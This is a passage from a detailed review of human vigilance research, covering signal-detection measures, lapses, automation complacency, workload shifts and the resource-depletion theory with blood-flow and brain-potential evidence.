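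Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the other group, they also included lures, which named creatures without four legs and were as common as targets. Lures attracted more false alarms, so the false-alarm rate had room to fall. When the researchers analysed all the words together, sensitivity seemed to decline in both groups. When they compared only targets with lures, they found that observers had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

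Fraulini and colleagues replied the following year that very low false-alarm rates distort the measure of caution as well as that of sensitivity, because both come from the same statistical model. Researchers therefore cannot dismiss a loss of sensitivity because of the low rates and then trust the same data to show a change in caution. Fraulini and colleagues also argued that the word task was unsuitable for testing ordinary vigilance, and that Thomson and colleagues had neglected decades of research, including studies of observers' expectations.

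The point about distortion is sound, but it leaves the older evidence for a loss of sensitivity uncertain too. Fraulini and colleagues relied heavily on the 1995 meta-analysis, and combining 42 studies does not remove an error that many of them share. They also noted that sensitivity declines on A′, an alternative measure that they describe as free of d′'s assumptions about the curves:

A′ = ½ + [(H − F)(1 + H − F)] ÷ [4H(1 − F)]

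In 2021, Jason McCarley and colleagues used simulations to show that A′ is also flawed, because it falls when an observer moves away from a neutral criterion even if true sensitivity stays the same. In the invented case where caution alone reduces hits from 84% to 76.5% and false alarms from 2% to 1%, A′ drops from 0.953 to about 0.937. In 2020, Feltmate and Klein had reported a fall of similar size, from about 0.905 to 0.886, as a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate qualified that result in their 2025 review, citing a large study with a similar task in which sensitivity appeared to fall only among people whose false-alarm rates were close to zero.

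In 1977 Jerison objected to the obvious solution of designing tasks that produce more false alarms. He argued that people on a real watch make few false alarms, and that an experiment that forces them to make more may no longer measure vigilance. He suspected that the scarcity of false alarms was a sign that signal detection theory might be the wrong theory for the problem, or only part of the right one.

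### Observers who stop looking

Lapses create a different error by lowering the calculated d′ of an operator who discriminates as well as ever while she is watching. In the earlier table, taking in nothing for about 13% of the time lowered an operator's calculated d′ from 3.05 to 2.72.

Occasional guesses make the error larger. If she pressed the button for one event in ten during her lapses, her hits would be about 74% and her false alarms about 3%, and d′ would be about 2.5. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* why yes-or-no reports cannot separate lapses from changes in sensitivity. The reports provide two numbers, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but the researcher needs to estimate four: sensitivity, the criterion, how often the observer lapses and how often she guesses yes during a lapse.

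Researchers can avoid this problem by varying the strength of the signal. The share of yes answers, plotted against signal strength, usually forms an S-shaped curve called a psychometric curve. A more cautious observer needs a stronger signal before she says yes, which moves the whole curve sideways. An observer who has lost sensitivity confuses strong and weak signals more often, which makes the curve less steep. Guesses raise the bottom of the curve, and lapses lower the top because someone who is not watching misses even the most obvious signals.

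McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared psychometric curves from the first and last blocks of a watch by 99 young adults. By the last block, the participants were more cautious, less sensitive and had more frequent lapses. The drop in sensitivity appeared even though the analysis allowed for the other two changes.

Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people, who judged the direction of an arrow and pressed a different key when it was slightly out of position. The data came from the large study that Klein and Feltmate cite. Its original analysis had shown a highly significant fall in A′, a measure of sensitivity, but the new analysis showed that caution and lapses increased while sensitivity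 did not change.

Román-Caballero and colleagues suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to keep a standard in memory, and that this memory became less precise while their perception stayed the same. This is close to Parasuraman's rule of 1979. The distinction matters in practice because an operator could refresh her memory by looking at the standard again, which is easier than restoring a tired visual system.

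Attempts to repeat the sensitivity loss have found little support for it. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*) ran an online version and found decisive evidence for more lapses and strong evidence for more caution. Their evidence for lower sensitivity was only "anecdotal", a statistical label for very weak support. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*) fixed their plan in advance and also attributed most of the decrement to caution and lapses. McCarley and Yamani took part in both studies, so the two are not fully independent. A separate group, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*), reached the same conclusion about caution with a different task.

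According to Gyles and colleagues, increased caution seems to account for most of the change in raw detections across studies that use psychometric curves. Lapses appear regularly but may account for fewer missed detections. In their own experiment, 180 people acted as cybersecurity officers, using four numbers shown every 1.5 seconds to judge whether a network was under attack. Between the first and last four minutes, the estimated share of time lost to lapses rose from 5% to 7%. Yet hits fell by only about one percentage point, too little to be clear evidence of a decrement. Participants had also become better at judging the numbers, which offset some of the effect of the lapses.

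A steady detection rate can therefore hide a growing tendency to lapse. However, the experiment lasted only 12 minutes and a fifth of the displays contained a signal, so it provides little evidence of how often an operator lapses in the third hour of a watch with nothing to report.

Eye movements provide more direct evidence that people stop looking. Gartenberg and colleagues placed their two letters so far apart that participants had to move their eyes to read both. Over the 40 minutes, participants looked at both letters less often and took longer to reach each one. The delay between reaching the second letter and responding grew most. Participants may have made some of their errors because they ran out of time before they had seen everything. An observer can still be watching without fully inspecting the display, so a sharp division between watching and lapsing is too simple.

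Klein and Feltmate conclude that low false-alarm rates and lapses can each make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not, but that researchers should not dismiss every apparent loss. They recommend repeating the comparisons that Parasuraman and See made, using methods that avoid these errors. On present evidence, the best-supported change is that operators become more cautious about reporting signals, and they often have lapses as well. A true loss of sensitivity is most plausible when events come quickly and the operator has to remember what normal looks like.

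### The same miss on a sensor display

Suppose an operator is watching a compound through a drone's camera at dusk and fails to report someone leaving by a side door. If she had become too cautious about reporting, she saw something move but decided it was probably an animal or a shadow, and she could still say where it went. Her supervisor could ask her to report doubtful sightings too, much as Broadbent and Gregory let their observers answer "not sure". The crew would then have more false reports to check, so the change makes sense only if missing a person is worse than the extra work.

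If she had lost sensitivity, the shape would have looked no different from the moving shadows around it. Encouraging her to report more would add many false alarms for each extra person found. She would do better with a clearer picture, or with an earlier image of the compound beside the live one so that she didn't have to compare the scene from memory. In a listening experiment described in the National Academies review, making the sounds abruptly louder halfway through a watch improved detection for the rest of the session, although the sudden change may also have roused the listeners.

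If her attention had lapsed, a clearer picture would have made little difference, because she would have missed a person even in bright light. How long the person stayed in view would matter more. In laboratory tasks, according to the same review, people detect longer signals more often, up to about four seconds. Someone who takes ten seconds to cross a yard will still be there after a two-second lapse, but not after a lapse of half a minute. The crew could find the person later on recorded video if someone had a reason to look.

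A supervisor could distinguish these failures by inserting test signals of different strengths into the picture. An operator who misses strong signals is probably not watching. If she reports the strong signals but misses faint ones, her false alarms and doubtful sightings would help show whether she can no longer see the faint signals or is reluctant to report them. The tests would have to be rare enough not to change how often she expects a signal. At one or two an hour, collecting enough responses could take many watches.

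## Complex displays, automated systems and sudden changes of load, 1960 to 1996

Most experiments in the dispute over sensitivity gave people one display, one kind of signal and nothing else to do. Real operators usually have more than one thing to watch, and often have other duties. From about 1960, psychologists studied more complicated displays, then tasks closer to real jobs, and eventually jobs in which software did much of the work.

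### Displays with many sources

In 1963 Harry Jerison reported a study in which people watched three clocks at once. According to the National Academies review, their performance declined from the first signal onward. With a single display, detections usually begin to fall only after five or ten minutes.

In experiments published between 1963 and 1965, J. A. Adams and his colleagues had people watch displays with between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment. Performance declined only slightly or not at all over several hours, but people missed signals throughout.

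A steady detection rate can therefore still be a poor one. In a hypothetical comparison, an operator watching one display falls from detecting 85% of signals to 75%, while an operator watching 36 sources stays at 60%. The first operator detects a larger share of signals throughout the watch, but a supervisor who looked only for a decline would be more concerned about that operator.

Performance may have stayed steady because nobody can look at 36 places at once, so people miss signals from the start, even when fresh. Other experiments show that when signals can appear in several places, people look mostly where signals are most common. Loud noise seems to strengthen this habit. Continuous noise above 90 decibels has little effect on people watching a single display, but it makes people watching several displays slower and less accurate. In a 1970 experiment, noise led people to neglect the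 edges of the display in favour of the more important events at its centre.

Another possibility is that demanding work holds people's attention better. In 1984 Joel Warm and his colleagues found that performance was steadier when vigilance tasks required more thought. But Michel Loeb and colleagues found in 1987 that beyond a fairly low level of demand, performance got worse and the decline returned. Jerison's three clocks might have exceeded that level, but then Adams's displays should have exceeded it too.

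In a thesis comparing two simulated jobs, monitoring and inspection, Darr found a pattern closer to Adams's. The 68 students seemed to detect fewer signals in the more complex job, but their performance declined less and they raised fewer false alarms. The jobs also differed in realism and in the kind of judgement they required, so complexity may not be the only cause.

Jerison had tried in 1959 to combine the influences on a watch into one equation, which Warm and Daniel Berch later revised:

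P = f(M, S, U, B, C)

In the equation P = f(M, S, U, B, C), performance (P) depends on which sense receives the signal (M, for modality), how conspicuous the signal is (S), how uncertain people are about when and where it will appear (U), the background of other events (B) and the complexity of the task (C). Nobody has worked out the function f, so the equation serves as a checklist. The National Academies review calls the findings on complexity perplexing because researchers have used complexity both to steepen the decline in performance and to remove it.

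Practice may account for some of the confusion. In 1981 Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider distinguished controlled processing, which is slow and takes effort, from automatic processing, which is fast and takes little. A fluent reader recognises a familiar word automatically, for example, but has to work through a long sum. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials so that they could detect targets automatically. Automatic detections stayed steady throughout the watch, while detections that needed controlled processing declined.

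Training might therefore prevent the decrement in some jobs. But people usually develop automatic detection only when the same things are always targets. An operator could learn to spot a standard warning symbol this way, but would find it harder to learn to spot anything suspicious at a compound, because a parked car might matter one day and not the next.

### Does the decline appear in real work?

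In the 1980s Robert Mackie, who had edited a volume of vigilance research in 1977, argued that laboratory studies had too little in common with real watches to be of much practical use. Laboratory volunteers are often students with little training. Their signals are simple and usually far more frequent than a radar operator's, and nobody gets hurt if they miss one. If their performance declines because they are bored with the experiment, a trained operator's might not decline at all when lives are at stake.

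Richard Johnson and Donna McMenemy tested a more realistic job in 1989. US soldiers stood in a firing position for three hours, as if on sentry duty in a foxhole, and watched a lifelike scene for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. When they saw one, they pressed a telegraph key and fired a rifle simulator. They took longer to detect targets as time went on, and their mood changed from vigour to fatigue. Johnson and McMenemy recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

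The participants were soldiers doing military work, so the result is hard to dismiss as something that happens only to students pressing buttons. But standing for three hours is tiring in itself, and the soldiers knew that nobody would shoot back. They also became slower to detect targets rather than failing to see them, although a slow detection can be as bad as a miss for a sentry. RAF operators on wartime patrols were looking for real submarines, and the patrol records also show a decline within the first hour.

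Realism does not seem to make watching more pleasant. In 1977 Richard Thackray and colleagues had people watch a simulated air traffic control display for an hour and report aircraft that left their assigned altitude. Afterwards the participants rated themselves more bored, strained, irritated and tired, and less attentive, than before.

Real crews can also share the watch, which laboratory volunteers seldom do. If two operators each detect 70% of signals and their misses are independent, together they should detect 1 − 0.3² = 91%. According to the National Academies review, teams did better than single observers in several experiments, no better in others, and worse in one. The calculation fails if both operators relax at the same dull moments, or if each relies on the other. In a 1969 experiment, another person's presence improved performance only when that person could see how well the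 observer was doing.

Hancock (2013) made a more radical objection in *In Search of Vigilance*. He accepted that detections fall when experimenters make people monitor a display, but asked how far the experimenters themselves create the effect. He described it as iatrogenic, the medical word for harm caused by treatment. On this view, detections fall because people become less willing or less able to continue a task that somebody else has imposed on them, not because they lose a capacity during the watch.

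A company that makes someone stare at a quiet screen for hours recreates the experimenter's conditions, so its operators will probably miss signals whichever description is correct. But if the task is the cause, changing the job would do more good than selecting more attentive people, and Hancock favoured redesigning the work.

Even so, the laboratory curve does not apply to every job that requires sustained attention. Cabrall (2016) reviewed experiments on driver vigilance and found little overlap between the tasks they used and those that produce the classic decrement. A driver who steers has something to do every few seconds, but driving becomes more like the laboratory tasks when software does the steering.

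More than 30 years after Mackie's complaint, researchers are still working out how to study watches outside the laboratory. *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026) offers practical guidance.

### From controller to supervisor

While psychologists argued about realism, operators' jobs were changing. In 1970 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a shift from active control to supervisory control. Plant operators had once opened valves and adjusted temperatures by hand, but computers increasingly did this while the operators watched for computer failures. If failures were rare, the job was much like Mackworth's Clock Test, except that the operator had more to watch.

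In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered what this change left people to do. She wrote mainly about industrial processes but also used examples from flying. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

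Bainbridge cited Mackworth when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. This overstates his results, because his participants were still detecting many of the double jumps after two hours. Her practical point still holds, since an operator who catches most failures can still miss a serious one. An alarm could alert the operator to a failure, but then someone would have to notice if the alarm broke.

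Taking over is difficult for different reasons. People lose skills they do not use, so an operator who was once expert at manual control may be clumsy after years of monitoring. The automation is also most likely to fail when conditions are unusual, which is when manual control needs the most skill. To make good decisions, the operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who takes over after a sudden failure has no time to do so.

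She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper was an argument rather than an experiment, and it implied that people would miss automation failures and would control the system worse after a period of only watching it.

### Failures of a reliable system

Raja Parasuraman, who had proposed the rule about memory and event rate, tested both ideas with colleagues at the Catholic University of America. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes two experiments with a simulated flying job that had three parts. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level, and watched four meters for any pointer that moved out of range.

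The first experiment examined the return to manual control. Eighteen people did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had software do one of them for the next ten, and then took it back for another ten. They repeated the cycle four times. Six other people served as a comparison and never had a task automated.

On average, people did no worse after taking the task back from automation than before they gave it up. This is mildly reassuring about short periods of automation, but it is weak evidence about a sudden handback. Each task was automated for only six people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. The researchers also averaged tracking errors over ten minutes, which would hide a few bad seconds at the start. Ten minutes without steering is far too short to test whether people lose skills over years. Parasuraman and colleagues said that longer periods of automation might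 have drawbacks.

Participants supervised the software imperfectly. It made occasional slow errors, such as letting the target drift, which they were supposed to remember and report afterwards. They reported 50% of the errors in tracking, 40% in meter-watching and 25% in fuel management. These figures probably understate how many errors they noticed, because they may have forgotten some.

The second experiment measured missed failures more directly. Another 24 people, aged 19 to 43, steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the meters. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, so only the pointer showed the fault, and the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

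For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some of them and 9 (56.25%) for the others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone worked for four half-hour sessions, and the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes of the fourth.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After that, people with the alternating software detected significantly more of its failures in every ten-minute period. Their detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth period, while the rate for people with constant software stayed low. When the software stopped working, people who had used the constant version improved but never caught up with the other group.

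The researchers called the problem complacency, a term that US aviation investigators used for a pilot who wrongly assumes that all is well and so stops checking. They explained it with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of something when they first meet it and keep that view as long as it behaves the same way. People could not settle on a view of software that alternated between good and bad performance.

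People did about equally badly whether the constant software caught 87.5% of the faults or only 56.25%. This is puzzling because people have good reason to watch software closely when it misses 7 faults in every 16. But each missed fault was corrected after ten seconds, and people received feedback only when they responded correctly, so a participant who rarely looked at the meters may not have discovered how bad the software was. With only about six people at each level, a real difference could also have gone unnoticed.

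"Complacency" may be a harsh word here. The researchers had told people to focus on steering and fuel, but also that the software was not completely reliable and that they must catch its failures. People with constant software steered and managed fuel no better than the others, so they gained nothing measurable by neglecting the meters. Still, they may have chosen where to look because of their instructions rather than misplaced trust.

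*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants. After about 20 minutes under automation, their detection of failures began to differ depending on whether the software's reliability was constant or varied. When they had only the meters to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of whether the reliability was constant.

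In a classic vigilance task, people's performance declines even when they have nothing else to do. In this experiment, the problem appeared only when they had other work, so competition for their attention must be part of the explanation. The difference between the groups also widened largely because people with alternating software improved. The experiment shows that time under automation affects monitoring, but it does not show the decline that Mackworth found.

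Failures were also much more common than in most real systems. Even the better constant software missed two faults every ten minutes. Software that caught 99% of faults arriving at the same rate would miss about one an hour, so a supervisor would wait nearly as long for a failure as some radar operators waited for an echo.

Robert Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to this situation in 1996, in an experiment where the automation failed only once during a half-hour session. People were more likely to miss the failure when they had several tasks to do. They were also more likely to miss it late in the session than early, which is nearer to the classic vigilance decrement. Because each person had only one failure to detect, the result depends on how many people caught it and cannot show how anyone's performance changed from minute to minute.

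The combined detection rate of operator and software can hide this weakness. Suppose the software catches 87.5% of faults and an operator detects half of those it misses. Of 16 faults in ten minutes, the software catches 14 and she catches one, so together they catch 15. If the software fails completely and she still detects half, she catches 8. A supervisor could have learned very little from their earlier record about how she would cope on her own.

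### Tank crews who wait and then fight

A supervisor's workload can jump when automation fails, as a soldier's does when fighting begins. The National Academies review is part of a 1993 study of such changes by the US National Research Council, the Academies' research arm. Under US Army doctrine at the time, tank crews would wait beside their vehicles at the edge of a battle zone for up to 72 hours with little to do, and then have to fight at once.

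According to the review, the number of possible targets would rise sharply when fighting began, with friendly and enemy vehicles mixed together. The review compared this to a fault in a nuclear power station, when scores of warning lights may come on but only a few are useful. Crews might also have to look for aircraft and ground forces at the same time. In a 1988 experiment, people detected fewer signals when they did two vigilance tasks at once, especially if one required comparing events with a standard held in memory.

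Those findings concern the difficulty of the new task itself. The review found only a handful of experiments on whether the quiet period beforehand makes it harder. In each, the researchers compared people who changed conditions partway through with people who had the later condition from the beginning.

In 1975 Judith Krulewitz and colleagues changed the event rate. In doctoral research completed in 1990, Jonathan Gluckman changed the number of vigilance tasks. In an experiment reported in 1992, Judi See, who led the 1995 meta-analysis, changed how conspicuous the signals were.

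| Experiment | Change during the watch | Result, compared with people who had the later condition throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Krulewitz and colleagues, 1975 | Slow events to fast | Considerably fewer detections |
| | Fast events to slow | Better performance |
| Gluckman, 1990 | One task to two | No difference |
| | Two tasks to one | Worse immediately after the change |
| See, 1992 | Conspicuous signals to faint | No difference |
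| | Faint signals to conspicuous | No difference |

People who moved from slow events to fast ones did worse than people who had inspected fast events all along, which is the result that would worry a tank commander most. Tiredness cannot easily explain this, because the people with the easier start should have been fresher. Earl Wiener got a similar result in 1977 when he changed the event rate between sessions, so the abruptness of the change was probably not the cause either.

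The review concluded that people judge the new event rate against the one they are used to, so a fast stream seems even faster after a slow one. Habit may also contribute, because laboratory events often arrive at regular intervals and people learn to rest between them. Events are 12 seconds apart at 5 a minute but only 2 seconds apart at 30 a minute, so someone who kept looking at the screen in the old rhythm would miss many events after the rate increased.

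Gluckman's participants, by contrast, did badly when a second task was removed. Adding one did not harm their performance beyond the difficulty of doing two tasks. The review suggests that hard work uses up effort and that performance suffers afterwards. The participants might also have kept dividing their attention between two places when only one mattered. Both explanations fit the drop in performance, which appeared immediately after the change.

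When signals become easier or harder to see, people can still look at the same events at the same intervals, so neither pace nor habit need change. This may be why See found no effect of the earlier condition. The experiments may disagree because "workload" covers several things, and a quiet period may do harm only if people learn a way of watching during it that no longer suits the job. No single experiment compared all three kinds of change, so this explanation goes beyond the data.

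In 1995, William Moroney, Warm and William Dember again tested the effect of changing the event rate. A change from slow to fast affected performance, as before. But people who moved from fast events to slow ones still performed worse than those who had watched slow events throughout, whereas in 1975 the same change had helped.

Research outside the vigilance tradition had also found that people do badly when work becomes easier. Cox-Fuenzalida, in *Effect of Workload History on Task Performance* (2007), describes three such studies. In 1973 R. W. Cumming and P. G. Croft raised and lowered the difficulty of a listening task in cycles, and performance was worse while the task was getting easier. They thought people had accepted more errors during the hard part and had not realised it was over. In 1980 Goldberg and Stewart gave people a visual cue that the demand was changing, and performance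 still suffered. In 1986 M. L. Matthews found that performance suffered for up to a minute after a sudden drop in workload, but not after a sudden rise.

Cox-Fuenzalida pointed out that the first two studies did not train people or measure their normal performance. Matthews trained his participants, but for 40 minutes on the same changing task, which might have bored or tired them before the test began. In Cox-Fuenzalida's experiment, 198 students listened to digits and pressed a key whenever they heard an odd, an even and an odd number in succession. The digits came at either 30 or 75 a minute, and each three-minute period contained ten signals whichever speed was used.

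She found that a sudden rise or fall in workload could make people slower and less accurate. A follow-up with a constant workload suggested that the change itself, rather than fatigue, was responsible.

She also used the type of error to look for a cause. If people were still working at the pace of the harder task, as Matthews believed, they should press the key too often once the task became easier. If they were recovering from the effort, they should miss signals instead. She favoured adaptation and recovery as the explanation.

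None of these experiments closely reproduces the tank crew's position. Her students heard a signal about every 18 seconds even in the easy condition, while a waiting crew might see nothing of interest for a day. When the fighting starts, the crew faces more frequent events and more tasks at the same time, and must also switch from watching to acting. The load-shift experiments measured how well people kept detecting signals. Later studies of drivers timed the handback itself, which was necessary to find out how quickly someone can start controlling a vehicle again.

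## The resource-depletion explanation

In some of the load-shift experiments, people did badly after hard work became easier, as if the hard work had used up a resource. According to the resource-depletion explanation, an ordinary watch also uses up a resource, causing the vigilance decrement.

According to the resource-depletion explanation, the operator must deliberately judge whether each event on the display is a signal, and each judgement draws on a limited mental capacity. Because events keep arriving, she uses this capacity faster than she can restore it. As it runs low, she judges less well, so she misses signals or responds to them slowly.

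In an invented example, an operator starts with 100 units of capacity, uses one on each event and recovers 20 a minute. At 15 events a minute she can watch indefinitely. At 24 events a minute she loses four units a minute and runs out after 25 minutes. At 30 she runs out after ten. Her performance should therefore fall faster when events come faster or when each judgement uses more capacity, and it should recover when she rests.

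In the example, the operator's capacity falls steadily to zero, but real detection rates usually fall early and then level off. The theory can explain this only with a further assumption, for example that capacity recovers faster when it is low, or that operators use less of it on each event as the watch goes on.

### From limited attention to depletion

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described attention as a limited supply of mental capacity that people divide among tasks. A limited supply explains why it is hard to do two things at once, but not why performance falls over time, since people could divide a constant supply the same way all day. Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies added the idea that continuous watching drains the supply.

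*Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) reports that Kahneman and Parasuraman treated the capacity as a single pool. From 1976, Christopher Wickens argued for several pools, each serving a different kind of mental work. In his view, an operator tired from judging positions on a screen might still be fresh for a task involving words.

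The best-known statement of the depletion view is *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008). Psychologists had usually regarded monitoring as undemanding and blamed the decrement on falling arousal. Warm and his colleagues argued that monitoring is demanding, citing evidence from performance, questionnaires and blood flow in the brain.

### Workload and stress

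Much of the questionnaire evidence comes from the NASA Task Load Index. People rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, along with their own effort, frustration and performance, and the ratings produce a score from 0 to 100. According to the National Academies review, vigilance tasks score near the top of the scale, generally higher than mental arithmetic, memory searches or grammatical reasoning. Scores rise when signals are fainter or events come faster.

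In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), Grier, Warm and colleagues tested whether people still find a watch demanding when it encourages them to respond by routine. Sixty-four students spent 50 minutes inspecting pictures of electronic parts, shown at 20 a minute. One in 20 was damaged. Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part, while the others pressed it for each good part. The second group was pressing almost constantly, so they should have slipped into a routine.

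Detections fell in both groups, and both rated their workload almost identically, near the top of the scale. Other students, who sorted playing cards by suit, rated theirs near the bottom. The students who kept watch also reported more distress and worry, and less engagement with their task, than the card sorters.

The comparison with card sorting is weaker than it looks, because the sorting lasted only four minutes. Fifty minutes of sorting might also have seemed demanding and unpleasant. The comparison between the two watching groups is fairer, but it poses a problem for the depletion account. Detections fell more steeply among students who pressed for damaged parts, although both groups rated the work equally demanding. If workload ratings measure how fast people use up their capacity, the declines should have been similar.

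Physical measures also suggest that watching is stressful. In 1971 Marianne Frankenhaeuser and colleagues compared a three-hour vigilance task with a busy task that used buttons, levers and pedals. The stress hormones adrenaline and noradrenaline rose during both. In a 1989 experiment described in the National Academies review, forehead muscle tension increased over an hour's watch, and people prone to tension headaches developed them. In another experiment, ratings of fatigue rose by 120% over 40 minutes.

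But the stress and effort people report may come from boredom. Mental demand and frustration contributed most to the high workload scores, and someone forcing herself to watch a dull screen can truthfully report great effort. People also give these ratings after the watch, when they may already be bored.

Defenders can point out that the ratings depend on how hard the signals are to see, as well as on how dull the task is. Grier and colleagues also cite a 1994 experiment in which absent-minded people detected as many signals as others but rated the task as more demanding. They seem to have kept up by trying harder. Both findings support the claim that watching takes effort, but neither shows that the effort uses up a capacity or that losing that capacity causes missed signals.

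Other evidence suggests that workload ratings and detection can change separately. In a 1991 experiment, brief puffs of air scented with peppermint or lily of the valley helped people detect more signals but did not make the task seem less demanding or stressful.

### Faster events and heavier demands on memory

If each judgement uses some capacity, performance should decline more steeply when people have more judgements to make, and it usually does. Performance suffers when events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of them, so the effect is not just people growing more cautious as signals become rarer.

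In 1987 Mark Scerbo and colleagues found that people performed worse when events came at irregular intervals than at regular ones. With irregular timing, people could not look away between events, and a depletion theorist would say this removed short chances to recover. But people may also have missed more events because they did not know when to look, even if their capacity stayed the same.

The account also predicts a steeper decline when each judgement requires memory, and its supporters interpret Parasuraman's 1979 results as showing this. Later experiments added a separate memory task to the watch. In 2004 Daniel Caggiano and Parasuraman found that detection of signals defined by position declined when people also had to remember positions, but not when they had to remember verbal material. This suggests separate pools of capacity. William Helton and Paul Russell later found that both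 kinds of memory task made the decline worse, which suggests a shared pool, although remembering positions worsened it more.

Other results don't fit the prediction. Guidetti and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance fell more steeply when people compared two digits on the screen than when they compared each pair of digits with the previous pair from memory. Gartenberg's experiment with pairs of letters, described earlier, does not clearly support the prediction either.

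Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, had 30 adults judge pairs of lines on two separate days. In one task they compared the two lines with each other, and in the other they compared both with a remembered length. The researchers expected more false alarms in the memory task but found more in the direct comparison task. Reaction times and overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the tasks. Simulations suggested that holding the remembered length in mind before each pair appeared might have helped prevent false alarms. If so, a demand on memory can help performance as well as drain capacity.

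Making a watch easier does not always reduce the decline either. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which performance fell markedly under low or high mental load, but not under intermediate load. Later work did not always reproduce this pattern. If the pattern is real, depletion could explain the decline at high load but not, by itself, the decline at low load.

### Blood flow in the brain

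Working brain tissue produces carbon dioxide, which widens nearby blood vessels and increases blood flow. Researchers can track this during a long watch with transcranial Doppler, an ultrasound method. A small probe in a headband sends sound through the thin bone at the temple into the middle cerebral artery, which carries about 80% of the blood to its side of the brain. Moving red blood cells change the frequency of the reflected sound, and the size of the change shows how fast the blood is flowing.

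Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009), in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, describe five studies by their own research group and its collaborators. In the first, published in 1998, David Mayleben and colleagues had people watch pairs of lines for 30 minutes. In one task, the signal was a pair with one line slightly taller than the other. In the second, both lines were taller than usual, which people had to judge from memory. Blood flow in the brain slowed as detections declined. It was faster overall in the memory task, especially on the right side of the brain.

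A control group looked at the same lines for 30 minutes with nothing to detect, and their blood flow stayed steady. Sitting still in front of a dull display therefore did not cause the slowing, which makes a general loss of arousal a less likely explanation. Tyler Shaw and colleagues later found the same difference over 40 minutes, with both flashes of light and bursts of noise. Blood flow slowed in people watching or listening for signals, but not in those with no task.

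In 2003 Edward Hitchcock and colleagues tested whether people could save capacity by watching only when necessary. Participants looked for aircraft on a collision course in a simulated air traffic display that changed 30 times a minute. Some heard the word "LOOK" as a warning that a signal would appear within the next five changes, or about ten seconds. The warnings were correct 100%, 80% or 40% of the time, and another group had none.

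Detection stayed steady for 40 minutes in the group with perfectly reliable warnings. It fell in the other groups, and it fell most in the group without warnings. When the aircraft were faint, blood flow on the right side of the brain followed the same order, slowing most without warnings and least with perfectly reliable ones. On the left side, or when the aircraft were easy to see, blood flow slowed by a similar amount in every group.

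*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* presents the Doppler studies as strong, independent evidence that capacity changes during a watch. The studies do show that something in the brain changes when people have to watch for signals. But blood flow would also slow if people gradually put less effort into the task, even with plenty of capacity left. Comparison with the control group cannot distinguish the two explanations because the controls had no task to withdraw effort from.

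Researchers also interpret blood flow differently from one finding to another. They take faster flow in the memory task to mean that people are using more capacity, but slowing flow during a watch to mean that people have less left. Blood flow may not show how much capacity remains, just as a car's rate of fuel consumption does not show how much fuel is in the tank.

In a 2007 study by Helton and colleagues, people watched for a particular letter in a demanding 12-minute task, and their detections declined while blood flow and blood oxygen stayed steady. Warm and colleagues suggest in their 2009 review that changes in blood flow take longer to appear. But if so, slowing blood flow can't start the decline, which usually comes early in longer watches too.

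### Electrical responses to signals

Scalp electrodes can show more precisely when the brain's response to an event changes. Haubert, Walsh and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical responses in 32 people as they looked for collision courses in 1,600 displays over 40 minutes (*Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, 2018). They compared the average responses in the two halves of the watch.

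One response, the P3b, appears about 300 milliseconds or more after an event and seems to reflect how people evaluate and categorise it. In the second half, the P3b to signals was smaller and began later. It shrank most in people whose sensitivity, d′, fell most. This fits the idea that late in a watch, people have less capacity to judge each event.

The N1, an earlier brain response that researchers associate with selective attention, became larger in the second half, although Haubert and colleagues had expected it to shrink. A general loss of capacity should not strengthen an early response to the display, so any depletion probably affects later judgement more than early perception.

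The change in the P3b has another possible explanation. Only 3.3% of displays contained a signal, so each half had about 26 signals, and people missed more of them in the second half. If missed signals produce a weaker P3b, the average P3b would shrink whether the misses came from depletion, wandering thoughts or anything else.

### Rest breaks as a test

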